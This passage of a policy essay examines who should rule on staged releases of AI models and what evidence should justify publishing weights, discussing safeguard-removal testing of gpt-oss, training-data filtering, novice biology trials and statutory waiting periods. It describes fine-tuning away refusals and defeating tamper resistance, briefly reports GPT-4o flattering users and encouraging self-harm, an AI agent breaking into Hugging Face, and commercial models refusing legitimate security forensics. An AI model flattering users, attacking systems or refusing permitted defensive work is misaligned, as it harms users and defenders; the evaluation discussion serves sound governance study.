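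That access matters because outside institutions lack people and equipment. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a Council on Foreign Relations article (Hatheway, 2026), reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which also owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. It adds that evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A regulator working under those terms could rule only on what the company chose to show it.

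The developer knows its model best and can decide within days, but it gains or loses money from the decision. An internal board could restrain it somewhat. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could review individual releases or commission outside reviews, and could specify when a staged release is appropriate. The board's usefulness depends on its members' expertise and resources, and on whether management must obey it.

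Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would have the final say. Judges are independent and have to give reasons, but they depend on the evidence the two sides present and have no laboratory of their own. They are better placed to review a decision than to make the first one.

### The staged release board

In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors would study a proprietary model during its staged release, with access to its training data and to gradients, which show how small changes to a model's internal numbers would affect its output. If the developer chooses those auditors, people can accuse it of favouritism, selective distribution and manipulating public opinion about its product. A neutral board, or federal auditors, would select people from a wider range of disciplines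 and parts of society. The board would also protect auditors who report unflattering findings.

OpenAI's choice of partners for GPT-2 shows the kind of problem the board would address. The four institutions were reasonable choices, but a board might have added fraud specialists or teachers worried about cheating, whose results might have pointed to other risks.

The proposed board would decide who takes part in a stage, but it has no stated power over when the stage ends. The paper doesn't say who would appoint the board's members or pay for their work. The board also wasn't designed to hold models back. The paper argues that, for the models of 2021, the benefits of release outweighed the harm from people skilled enough to misuse a released model but unable to build one.

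A legislature could also let the board decide when a model moves to the next stage, since the board would already receive the testers' findings. But if the board chose the testers, it might overlook a danger that none of them was qualified to find. It should therefore publish its list of testers and let outsiders propose additions before it decides.

The board would also need secret information in some cases. The Working Group recommends a small group of authorised specialists for topics such as nuclear or biological weapons, and a much wider range of participants for bias and effects on society. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and turn sensitive findings into guidance that others can use. A board could follow both suggestions by giving a few members security clearances. But it would then hold secrets about every leading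 model, which the Council on Foreign Relations article warns would make such a body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

The table gives a rough comparison of the candidates for both jobs.

| Decision-maker | Technical expertise | Classified threat information | Speed | Independence from developers | Accountability | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | Limited | Months or years | Exposed to lobbying | High, through elections | Keeping an outdated line |
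| Security agency | High on attacks, uneven elsewhere | Best | Days or weeks | High, but exposed to political pressure | Low, because evidence is secret | Blocking too much |
| Civilian regulator or safety institute | Growing, but short of staff | Through partner agencies | Weeks or months | Fairly high | Through ministers and courts | Missing what the company doesn't show |
| Standards body | High, partly from industry | Little unless cleared | Years for formal standards, faster for a dedicated body | Depends on funding | Weak without a public supervisor | Setting a test that suits its members |
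| Independent board | Broad if well chosen | Little unless cleared | Weeks or months | High if others appoint and fund it | Through published reasons and appeals | Missing a danger outside its members' fields |
| Court | Low | Case by case | Weeks to years | High | Through written reasons and appeals | Deferring to the better-prepared side |
| Developer | Highest on its own model | Little | Days | None | Through its own policy and later lawsuits | Publishing too early |

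No candidate does well enough on every count to both set the rules and apply them. The legislature should probably fix the stages and the kinds of harm that justify a delay, while a public regulator or safety institute writes and updates the measurable thresholds. An independent board, including some members who have security clearance, would rule on each model using information from the security agency, and either side could appeal to a court. This process takes time and money, so it makes sense only for the few models above the computing line or with especially dangerous training data.

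### One borderline model, three decisions

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, had given less clear results. With its refusals trained away, it scores 61% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The best open-weight model scores 58% and human experts about 63%, and a model's score can vary by four points between runs. The company has offered Heron through its API for four months and now wants to publish the weights.

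A security agency knows that one group of would-be attackers has repeatedly failed at a particular laboratory step. Its testers find that Heron helps with that step, and within three weeks the agency refuses to let the release move to the next stage. The company receives a short letter that doesn't give the reason. Nobody outside the agency can check whether the group is still active, or whether older models help just as much with that step.

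An independent board notices that three points is less than the normal variation in scores. It recruits two biology groups, which spend ten weeks comparing novices using Heron with novices using the older open model. They find no clear difference, and the board approves publication and explains why. Nobody told the board about the step that worries the agency, so it was not examined.

The developer's published policy is to withhold weights that offer substantially more help than existing open models. It decides that three points isn't substantial and publishes the weights within a week, because a competitor expects to release a similar model next month. Some of its staff may have noticed how well Heron handles the difficult step, but under the policy only the overall score counts.

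The possible decision-makers could disagree even if they had the same facts. Suppose everyone accepts that publishing now, instead of in six months, carries a 0.8% chance of an attack costing $50 billion, and that the delay would cost the company and the public $500 million in lost benefits. The expected damage from publishing now is $400 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so publishing now is slightly better for society. The two options would break even if the chance of an attack were 1%, which is $500 million divided by $50 billion.

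The agency's officials might expect to take the blame for the whole attack but for only a tenth of the cost of delay. Their break-even point would be 0.1%, so they would refuse. A company that would bear 5% of the attack's cost and collect a fifth of the benefits has a break-even point of 4% ($100 million divided by $2.5 billion). It would publish at 0.8%, which is the right decision in this case, but also at 3%, which would be a serious mistake.

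A board's break-even point would be near 1% only if its members were held equally accountable for releasing a model too early and for delaying it too long. That is hard to arrange because an attack makes the news, while a clinic that waits six months for a better model usually doesn't. The board could at least be required to publish an estimate of the harm each delay causes. If the agency had told two cleared members about the laboratory step, they could have asked the biologists to test it during the same ten weeks.

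## What evidence should allow a model to move from API access to open weights?

Whoever rules on a model needs a legal standard, especially for releasing its weights, because nobody can undo that step. The clearest published version is Anthony Barrett's, quoted in a footnote to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Barrett would have developers begin with secured or structured access and publish the weights only after meeting two conditions. First, no substantial risks or harms have emerged during the early stage "over a sufficient time period". Second, the developer has reached "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management", covering accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

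A statute would have to replace both uses of "sufficient" with criteria an authority can check. A clean record is much easier to check than confidence, so a legislature might be tempted to rely on the record alone.

### Why a clean record proves little

A clean record at the API stage shows how a model behaves with its protections on, and those protections do not carry over to open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that thousands of open text models already circulate in versions modified specifically to disable safeguards.

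Suppose a company's filters and refusals stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse, and 100 people each try once during the API stage. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The model could therefore have a clean record at that stage even if it would help all 100 people once its weights were public and they could bypass those protections.

If the law guarantees open weights after an API stage with little detected misuse, the most capable attackers have a reason to wait until that stage ends.

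Hosted fine-tuning might give a more realistic picture of how people would misuse the open model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a release stage would typically not want to restrict what customers train on, because it wants to observe that misuse. They think malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their training data. This seems optimistic, since users could still fear having their accounts closed or being contacted by the police. The developer would also have to tolerate some misuse on its own servers to study it.

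The API stage is still useful for finding problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. Problems found at the API stage are therefore a good reason not to release the weights, but finding none is only a weak reason to release them.

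The developer's logs of blocked attempts may be more useful than its count of incidents. If hundreds of accounts sought help with one kind of attack and the filters stopped them, the authority knows which ability to test with the filters removed.

### Testing what a downloader would have

The most direct evidence comes from testing a model with its safeguards removed. The best-documented example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b before it published the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, good equipment, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers made a copy that no longer refused requests, then trained further copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

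They compared these copies with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

A regulator who tests only the release version of a model can miss abilities hidden by its refusals. On one test of long written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model scored above the experts.

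The model was weaker on practical problems and still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, found that the biology copy was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model.

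The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity, partly because the original model never refused those tests. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks unaided. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the specially trained copy came within three points of o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might deter someone attacking a live system, where failures attract attention, but not someone privately searching published code for flaws. The number of attempts a test allows should therefore match the attack it represents.

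According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" capability threshold and might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, without greatly advancing it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. While the work was under way, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and both were competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss on biology tests. Part of the case for releasing the weights therefore rested on models that two other companies had just released.

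The study probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to rival models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But it may have understated how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) saw a draft and unpublished details, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It declined a request to use a stronger testing set-up across all the evaluations, which it expected to add little. These reviewers could only advise, but a statute could give an outside board the power to require such a change.

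### How Inkling compares

Before it published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons-related knowledge and hacking. It reports that the copies gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

Of the four outside organisations that tested Inkling, only FAR.AI examined weapons and cybersecurity, the dangers that matter most in a decision about open weights. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at whether the model might scheme or sabotage its task.

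OpenAI's gpt-oss study went further than Thinking Machines' study in two respects. Thinking Machines describes copies that it trained to comply, but OpenAI also trained copies to get better at the dangerous tasks. OpenAI published scores against named rivals instead of only giving its conclusions in words, as Thinking Machines did. Both studies would equally satisfy a law that required only "testing with safeguards removed."

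When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tampering tests before release. They also found no standard procedure for these tests. Results depend on the testers' choice of data, settings and method, and a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering can fail against another. An authority should therefore want at least two teams to test a model.

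### Can a model resist retraining?

If developers could publish models that stay safe when people tamper with them, a much wider range of models could qualify for open release. Most attempts have failed. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the methods, the best last for only several hundred steps (rounds of adjusting the weights). A regulator shouldn't accept a developer's claim of resistance until someone else has tried to break the model's safeguards.

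A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a keyword list and, in some versions, used a small classifier to check the flagged ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version removed about 8% to 9% of the documents.

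The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects but poorly on harmless questions chosen to stand in for dangerous biology. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. That was more than ten times what the team's comparison methods withstood.

A downloader could get around the filtering of training data by supplying the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the relevant information, as a web search would, the models could use it. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested resisted an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. A test for moving to open weights that gave credit for filtering would therefore have to let testers use search tools.

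The experiment was also small. The team trained its ordinary model only until it answered half of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. Thinking Machines acknowledges that larger models might be able to work out what the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues had roughly halved the biology-related training data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect, although halving the data is much weaker than removing nearly all of it.

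Casper and colleagues think filtering can work for a whole scientific field but are unsure about hacking, because the knowledge that attackers need overlaps so much with what defenders need. They also doubt that resistance to thousands of steps of retraining is much of a barrier, since those steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A regulator could record resistance as an estimate of the money, expertise and data an attacker would need, and compare it with the resources of the people it worries about, who may well spend $500 if $50 isn't enough.

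### Trials with people

These tests all measure what a model can do, not whether it helps an untrained person do something dangerous. The best way to find that out is to give some people the model and compare them with people who don't have it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The providers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results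 without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with AI also tended to get further before failing. But their models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

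Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, a large help. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. Four people with AI completed them, compared with five without it. Even if ten people with AI had done so, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the 6.6% completion rate without AI.

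The trial suggests that benchmark scores overstate what novices can achieve. Leading models were already outscoring experts on some biology tests, but beginners who used them did not finish the work more often. Applying this result to later models would be risky, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers had released more capable models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A trial for an advancement test would have to use the model under review, with its refusals removed, and the authority would have to wait for the results.

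### Are the defenders ready?

The evidence could also cover whether the people who would have to cope with the release are ready for it. Thinking Machines describes this readiness as layers of defence, in which organisations patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers build tools that use AI to strengthen defences more widely. It has yet to settle how to measure that readiness.

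For software flaws, a measure of defenders' readiness is at least conceivable. Suppose defenders with early access find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs. Software makers issue fixes for 900, and by the end of the stage 60% of the affected computers have installed them. If the flaws matter equally and affect similar numbers of computers, the fixes have removed 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of the exposure. Counting only the fixes issued would make defenders look nearly ready, although almost half of the exposure remained.

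The installation figure is useful only if defenders have found the right flaws. An attacker with the open model may find others, so the authority should also have a separate team look for new flaws near the end of the stage. If that team finds few, defenders have probably found many of the flaws the stage was meant to expose. If it keeps finding serious flaws at the same rate, a high installation figure is weak evidence that the weights are ready for release.

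Readiness is harder to define for biological threats. An authority could count stocks of protective equipment or measure how quickly laboratories detect an unusual infection, but neither figure would show how much danger a particular model adds. Biological defences also take so long to build that a readiness condition could easily delay release indefinitely, so the test should depend mainly on the model's capability.

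A developer can offer defenders access and money, but it can't make a hospital install a patch. A strict readiness condition would hold back a careful developer because defenders were slow, and a rival might oppose the release by claiming to be unprepared. An independent body should therefore measure readiness.

### How small steps add up

The conclusions about gpt-oss and Inkling both rest partly on marginal risk. An authority using the same approach would have to choose a baseline to compare each model with, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish.

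The AI Policy and Governance Working Group recommends analysing marginal risk across the whole range of access instead of comparing only fully open models with fully closed ones. For a staged release, it is useful to compare the model behind an API with the same model once its weights are public, and to compare the new model with existing open models. A model could seem unremarkable compared with those open models and still become much more useful to attackers once its developer stopped monitoring it.

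The small increases between OpenAI's GPT-2 releases added up, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level in the same way.

Suppose open-weight models currently create a 1% chance of a major attack each year, and the law prohibits any release that would raise the existing chance by more than a tenth. If each new model raises it by exactly a tenth, every release passes, even though the risk grows each time.

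| Release | Yearly chance of a major attack | Increase over the previous level | Marginal test | Fixed ceiling of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | – | – | Below |
| 1st | 1.10% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| 4th | 1.46% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| 7th | 1.95% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| 8th | 2.14% | 10% | Pass | Fail |
| 12th | 3.14% | 10% | Pass | Fail |
| 24th | 9.85% | 10% | Pass | Fail |

If six developers each published two models a year, they would reach the 24th release in two years, with nearly ten times the original risk, though no developer would have done anything the law considered significant. Measurement error makes the problem worse. If a test cannot distinguish models less than four points apart, a three-point gain counts as no gain, but eight such gains add up to 24 points.

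An absolute threshold, such as the 2% ceiling in the table or OpenAI's "High" level, keeps the accepted risk from climbing. But refusing to release a model above the ceiling achieves much less once a similar open model is already in circulation, perhaps from a foreign developer. A ceiling is also only as reliable as the test used to apply it, and nobody can measure the yearly chance of an attack directly.

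A fixed baseline has some of the advantages of both approaches. The regulator could compare every new model with the open models available on a particular date. If the law allowed risk to rise no more than 50% above that date's level, the fifth release in the example would fail because it would bring the total increase to 61%. The regulator would eventually have to update the date, but it would do so openly and explain why the higher risk was acceptable.

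OpenAI assessed both marginal and absolute risk for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues recommend that other developers consider absolute risk as well. In a statute, a marginal comparison is useful for identifying harmless releases that need little scrutiny, but an absolute ceiling is better for deciding when to refuse a release.

### Who has to prove what

The biology trial, which had 153 participants, could support opposite decisions depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the law let the authority refuse a release only by showing that the model helped novices, the authority would lose, because the trial's plausible range for a typical task included no help. If the law instead let the developer publish only by showing that the model did not double a novice's chance of success, the developer would lose, because the range extended to 2.62 times.

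In 2024 NTIA put the burden of proof on the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* calls NTIA's test for intervening "a relatively high standard". That standard was reasonable for a ban, but a staged-release law could require less evidence to refuse the release of weights, because the model stays available through the API and the developer can apply again.

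If developers bore the whole burden of proving that a model was safe, advanced models could never pass. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon become impossible.

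Legislators can avoid both extremes by dividing the burden. The developer could not publish the weights until it had supplied specified evidence, including access for independent testers. The authority would then have to identify a particular danger before it could refuse, such as a result above the ceiling or a credible range that crossed it. It could not refuse because of a general worry about unknown risks or a missing test that the law had never required.

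Someone still has to choose the ceiling. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that engineers in mature industries can sometimes look up an acceptable level in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but that frontier AI has no such standard.

Some inconclusive results are easier to resolve than others. If a trial was too small, the authority can order a larger one. If two teams reached different results because they used different methods, they can exchange methods and repeat the work. If experts disagree about whether a benchmark is relevant to real attacks, a trial with people might help, but more runs of the benchmark won't. The authority should have to identify why a result is inconclusive and order only tests that could change its decision.

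### A sample advancement test

A legislature could combine these points in a provision like this one, which assumes that a regulator sets the thresholds and an independent board rules on each model:

1. Two teams independent of the developer test copies of the model with its refusals removed. In each listed field of danger, they also train a copy to perform as well as it can, using search tools and at least the budget that the regulator has set for a well-resourced attacker.
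2. If no copy scores higher in any field than the open-weight models available on a fixed reference date, the developer may publish the weights.
3. Otherwise, the board approves publication only if the upper end of each result's 90% range is below the regulator's ceiling for that field.
4. The developer gives the board its records from the API stage, including blocked attempts at misuse. The teams test any serious pattern that the records reveal.
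5. Where defenders can repair the weaknesses that the model exposes, the board also checks that repairs have reached the share of affected systems that the regulator requires.
6. If a result's range crosses the ceiling, the board orders one further test that could settle the matter. If the answer is still unclear, the weights stay private, the board publishes its reasons as far as security allows, and the developer may apply again with new evidence.

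The second rule spares ordinary models a long process, and the fixed date stops a series of small steps from raising the baseline unnoticed. The sixth rule counts the remaining doubt against the developer, but only for models that outperform the reference models and might exceed the ceiling.

OpenAI's results suggest that gpt-oss would probably have failed the second rule if the reference date had been before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, because its specially trained copy generally outperformed DeepSeek's model. It would then have needed to stay below the ceiling. OpenAI judged that it was below "High", but some of the company's tests had margins of error several points wide, so the board might have ordered another test. With a later reference date, gpt-oss might have passed almost at once, so the regulator's choice of date could matter as much as the test results.

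The provision is also weak because its ceilings would rest largely on test scores. The biology trial showed that a model can score high and still give novices little help, so a ceiling could hold back a fairly harmless model. It could also miss a model like Heron, whose overall score did not reveal its help with one difficult step.

The teams can test only with today's methods. After publication, other people will develop better tools and training techniques and apply them to the same weights, so a model that was just below the ceiling could later exceed it. The regulator could set a lower ceiling to allow for this, but it would have to guess how much lower. Testing could also miss dangers outside the listed fields, because nobody would look for them unless the API records showed signs of them.

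Testing would also be expensive. If the regulator copied OpenAI's assumption of an attacker with at least $1 million of computing, two teams each testing in two fields could spend $4 million on one model, before staff costs. A smaller budget would let more developers take part, but the board would learn only what a less well-funded attacker could do.

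## Should the waiting period be fixed by statute or depend on the evidence?

Even a good advancement test doesn't settle how long the next stage of release should wait for the test result, or what happens if no result comes. A statute could set the waiting period in one of three ways.

Under a fixed delay, the law sets the number of days between API access and open weights, and every covered model waits that long whatever its test results. Under an evidence-only rule, a developer may publish the weights once the model passes the test, whether that takes two weeks or ten years. A hybrid rule also relies on the test, but it gives the authority a deadline, allows a limited number of extensions for stated reasons, and lets the developer publish if the authority still hasn't ruled. The review in the American AI Security Act is a hybrid, with a deadline and a possible extension.

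So far, companies have set their own waiting periods. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists some of them. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, and published gpt-oss on the day of the announcement. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights 11 days later.

A fixed delay is the easiest rule to enforce, because officials only need to check the date and there is no ruling to lobby over. It also doesn't make the steps between public models larger. If every model arrives 60 days late, the public sees the same sequence 60 days later. Under an evidence-only rule, an authority might hold back three models in a row and then clear a fourth, and the public would get four steps at once. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about jumps like this, because society may be less prepared for them than for steady improvement.

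Under a fixed delay, the release date does not depend on what testers learn. If the date depends only on the evidence, an official who fears blame for a disaster can always ask for one more test, and the company can't appeal until the official makes a decision.

### What defenders can do while they wait

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between the most advanced models and those anyone can obtain an "adaptation buffer". It is a limited period in which people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

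Toner doesn't think a government could extend this period indefinitely. Training the world's best model costs more each year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls steeply. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a particular ability out of reach, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, officials would have to monitor more and more people and increasingly ordinary computers. She expects this would fail and also damage freedom, but she favours short delays, provided people use the time.

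In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread. They said that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner's buffer applies to a capability, whereas a statutory waiting period applies to one company's model. If three companies have models equally good at hacking, the buffer ends when the first company publishes its model's weights, even if the other two still have months to wait. A legislature could instead set one waiting period per capability, starting when testers first find it in any covered model. A company that reached the same capability three months later would wait only for the remaining time.

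The buffer grows if everyone gets the capability later, for example because weights stay private for a while. It also grows if the capability is recognised sooner, which is why Toner welcomes trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A law that starts the waiting period when a company opens its API makes no use of early recognition. If internal tests reveal the danger two months before launch, defenders could have those two months as well.

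For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, getting the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches. Several of the biological measures would take years, so a statutory wait of a few months could cover only part of the work.

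She also doubts that adaptation will always be enough. Several dangers could arrive within a few years of each other. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

Software flaws show most clearly why defenders need a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes two races over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The paper reports that turning a patch into an attack once took days or weeks and now takes hours. A waiting period that ended when companies issued their patches would therefore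 end too early, because users would not yet have installed them.

Landolt and colleagues treat the timing of a release as a game. The laboratory first chooses how long defenders have the new model before the public does, and then defenders and attackers compete over a set of flaws. If both sides get the model at once, attackers keep the advantage of a shorter path. If neither side gets it, their positions don't change. If only defenders have it for a while, they are a generation ahead, and this option did best across the range of assumptions the researchers tried. In practice, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

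The game has two weaknesses as a guide to legislation. Its figures for how fast each side works are estimates from a panel of language models rather than measurements. It also keeps the attacker a generation behind until the laboratory releases the model to everyone, which assumes that the attacker cannot get a similar model any other way.

Defenders also need a version of the model that will not refuse legitimate security work. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models through their APIs, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending sensitive records to a provider. If a statute counts API access as time for defenders to prepare, it should require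 the developer to give vetted defenders a way around the ordinary filters.

### A 60-day delay against a 20-day test

Suppose a harmless model and a dangerous one are both ready for release on day 0, and defenders need 120 days to prepare for the dangerous one. One possible law makes every model wait 60 days. Another requires a 20-day test, after which a model that passes is released and a model that fails stays private until the defenders are ready.

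| Rule and result | Days the harmless model waits | Days the public is exposed to the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60-day delay | 60 | 60 |
| 20-day test, right about both models | 20 | 0 |
| 20-day test, wrongly clears the dangerous model | 20 | 100 |
| 20-day test, wrongly holds the harmless model | 120 | 0 |

The fixed delay holds back the harmless model for 60 days with no benefit, and still releases the dangerous one 60 days too soon. The test releases the harmless model 40 days earlier than the fixed delay does, but if it wrongly clears the dangerous model, that model is released 100 days too soon.

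If the test has probability p of wrongly clearing the dangerous model, the expected exposure is 100p days, which is less than the 60 days under the fixed delay whenever p is below 60%. Judged only by exposure, a test that misses the danger more than half the time could therefore still be better than the fixed delay.

That is a very low bar, partly because it counts only exposure and not the delay to harmless models. An authority that failed every model would eliminate exposure, but every harmless model would wait 120 days. If the chance of wrongly holding a harmless model is q, that model waits 20 + 100q days on average, which is less than 60 only when q is below 40%. Deciding by coin toss would mean less exposure than the fixed delay (50 days against 60) but a longer average wait for harmless models (70 days against 60). A test is clearly better than the fixed delay only if it keeps both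 kinds of error down.

Early days of exposure are also worse than later ones, because the defenders have done only a sixth of their work by day 20 and half by day 60. If the harm on each day is proportional to the work still undone, the total harm from publication to day 120 is equivalent to 15 days at full vulnerability under the fixed delay, and almost 42 after a wrong clearance on day 20. The break-even error rate then falls from 60% to 36%.

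The example also assumes that defenders work at the same speed under either rule. Without a test, they may not know what to prepare for and may do little during the fixed delay. If a test wrongly clears the model, they may stop preparing because they think it is safe. Testing matters under both laws, so the choice is whether its result can change the release date.

Errors are also more likely for some models than for others. AI Frontiers notes that the risks of open models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a model at the frontier may pose unfamiliar risks. Testers of models behind the frontier can rely on experience with similar ones. For frontier models, a short minimum wait in addition to the test would give people time to notice a danger that the testers hadn't thought to look for.

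### When withholding delays the wrong people

In the example, attackers get the dangerous model only when its developer publishes it. In reality, they might steal it, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on its answers, or use a comparable model from someone else. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have none of these options. Daniel Commey's paper *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, first published in July 2026, examines what follows if withholding a model delays defenders more than the most capable attackers.

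Commey compares four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or screens its users and doesn't publish the weights.
- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights, which the developer publishes at once with the model's default refusals in place.
- Minimally restricted open weights, which the developer publishes at once with few refusals.

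The comparison involves three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can pursue substitutes for a model they can't get directly. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, but their number grows as access gets easier. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some can act faster than others.

Each group finds a substitute at a yearly rate λ (lambda), so its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt) and its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, the chance of having a substitute would be 61% for these adversaries and 50% for defenders. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, adding 50 percentage points for defenders but only 39 for sophisticated adversaries, though opportunistic attackers would gain almost 100.

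The result reverses if, for example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5. Release then adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. Even when defenders gain more, release may do net harm, because a unit of attacking ability may do more harm than a unit of defensive ability prevents.

#### The threshold

In a simplified version of the comparison, there can be a rate of adversary substitution above which broad release does more good than control. Let M be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day, and let L be the amount by which release would be worse than control if they could never find a substitute. Commey discounts later harms at a yearly rate ρ. The advantage of release over control is then

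−L + M × λ/(λ + ρ).

As λ rises, adversaries get the capability sooner anyway, so withholding prevents less of M. The advantage of withholding reaches zero when λ = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = L/M.

For example, suppose M is 100 units of harm, L is 50 and the discount rate is Commey's 0.35. The threshold is then 0.35 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of nearly three years. Release is better if adversaries would, on average, find a substitute sooner than that. If L is 80, the threshold is 1.4 a year, and release is better only if adversaries would take less than about eight and a half months on average. If L is 100 or more, there is no threshold, because control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. There is also no threshold if release would be better even without substitutes.

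The threshold falls when many independent defenders can each protect something that a central team would miss, as long as release brings in more of them. To use the threshold, a regulator would need to estimate L and M, which both depend on the harm from attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

#### The odds that a head start works

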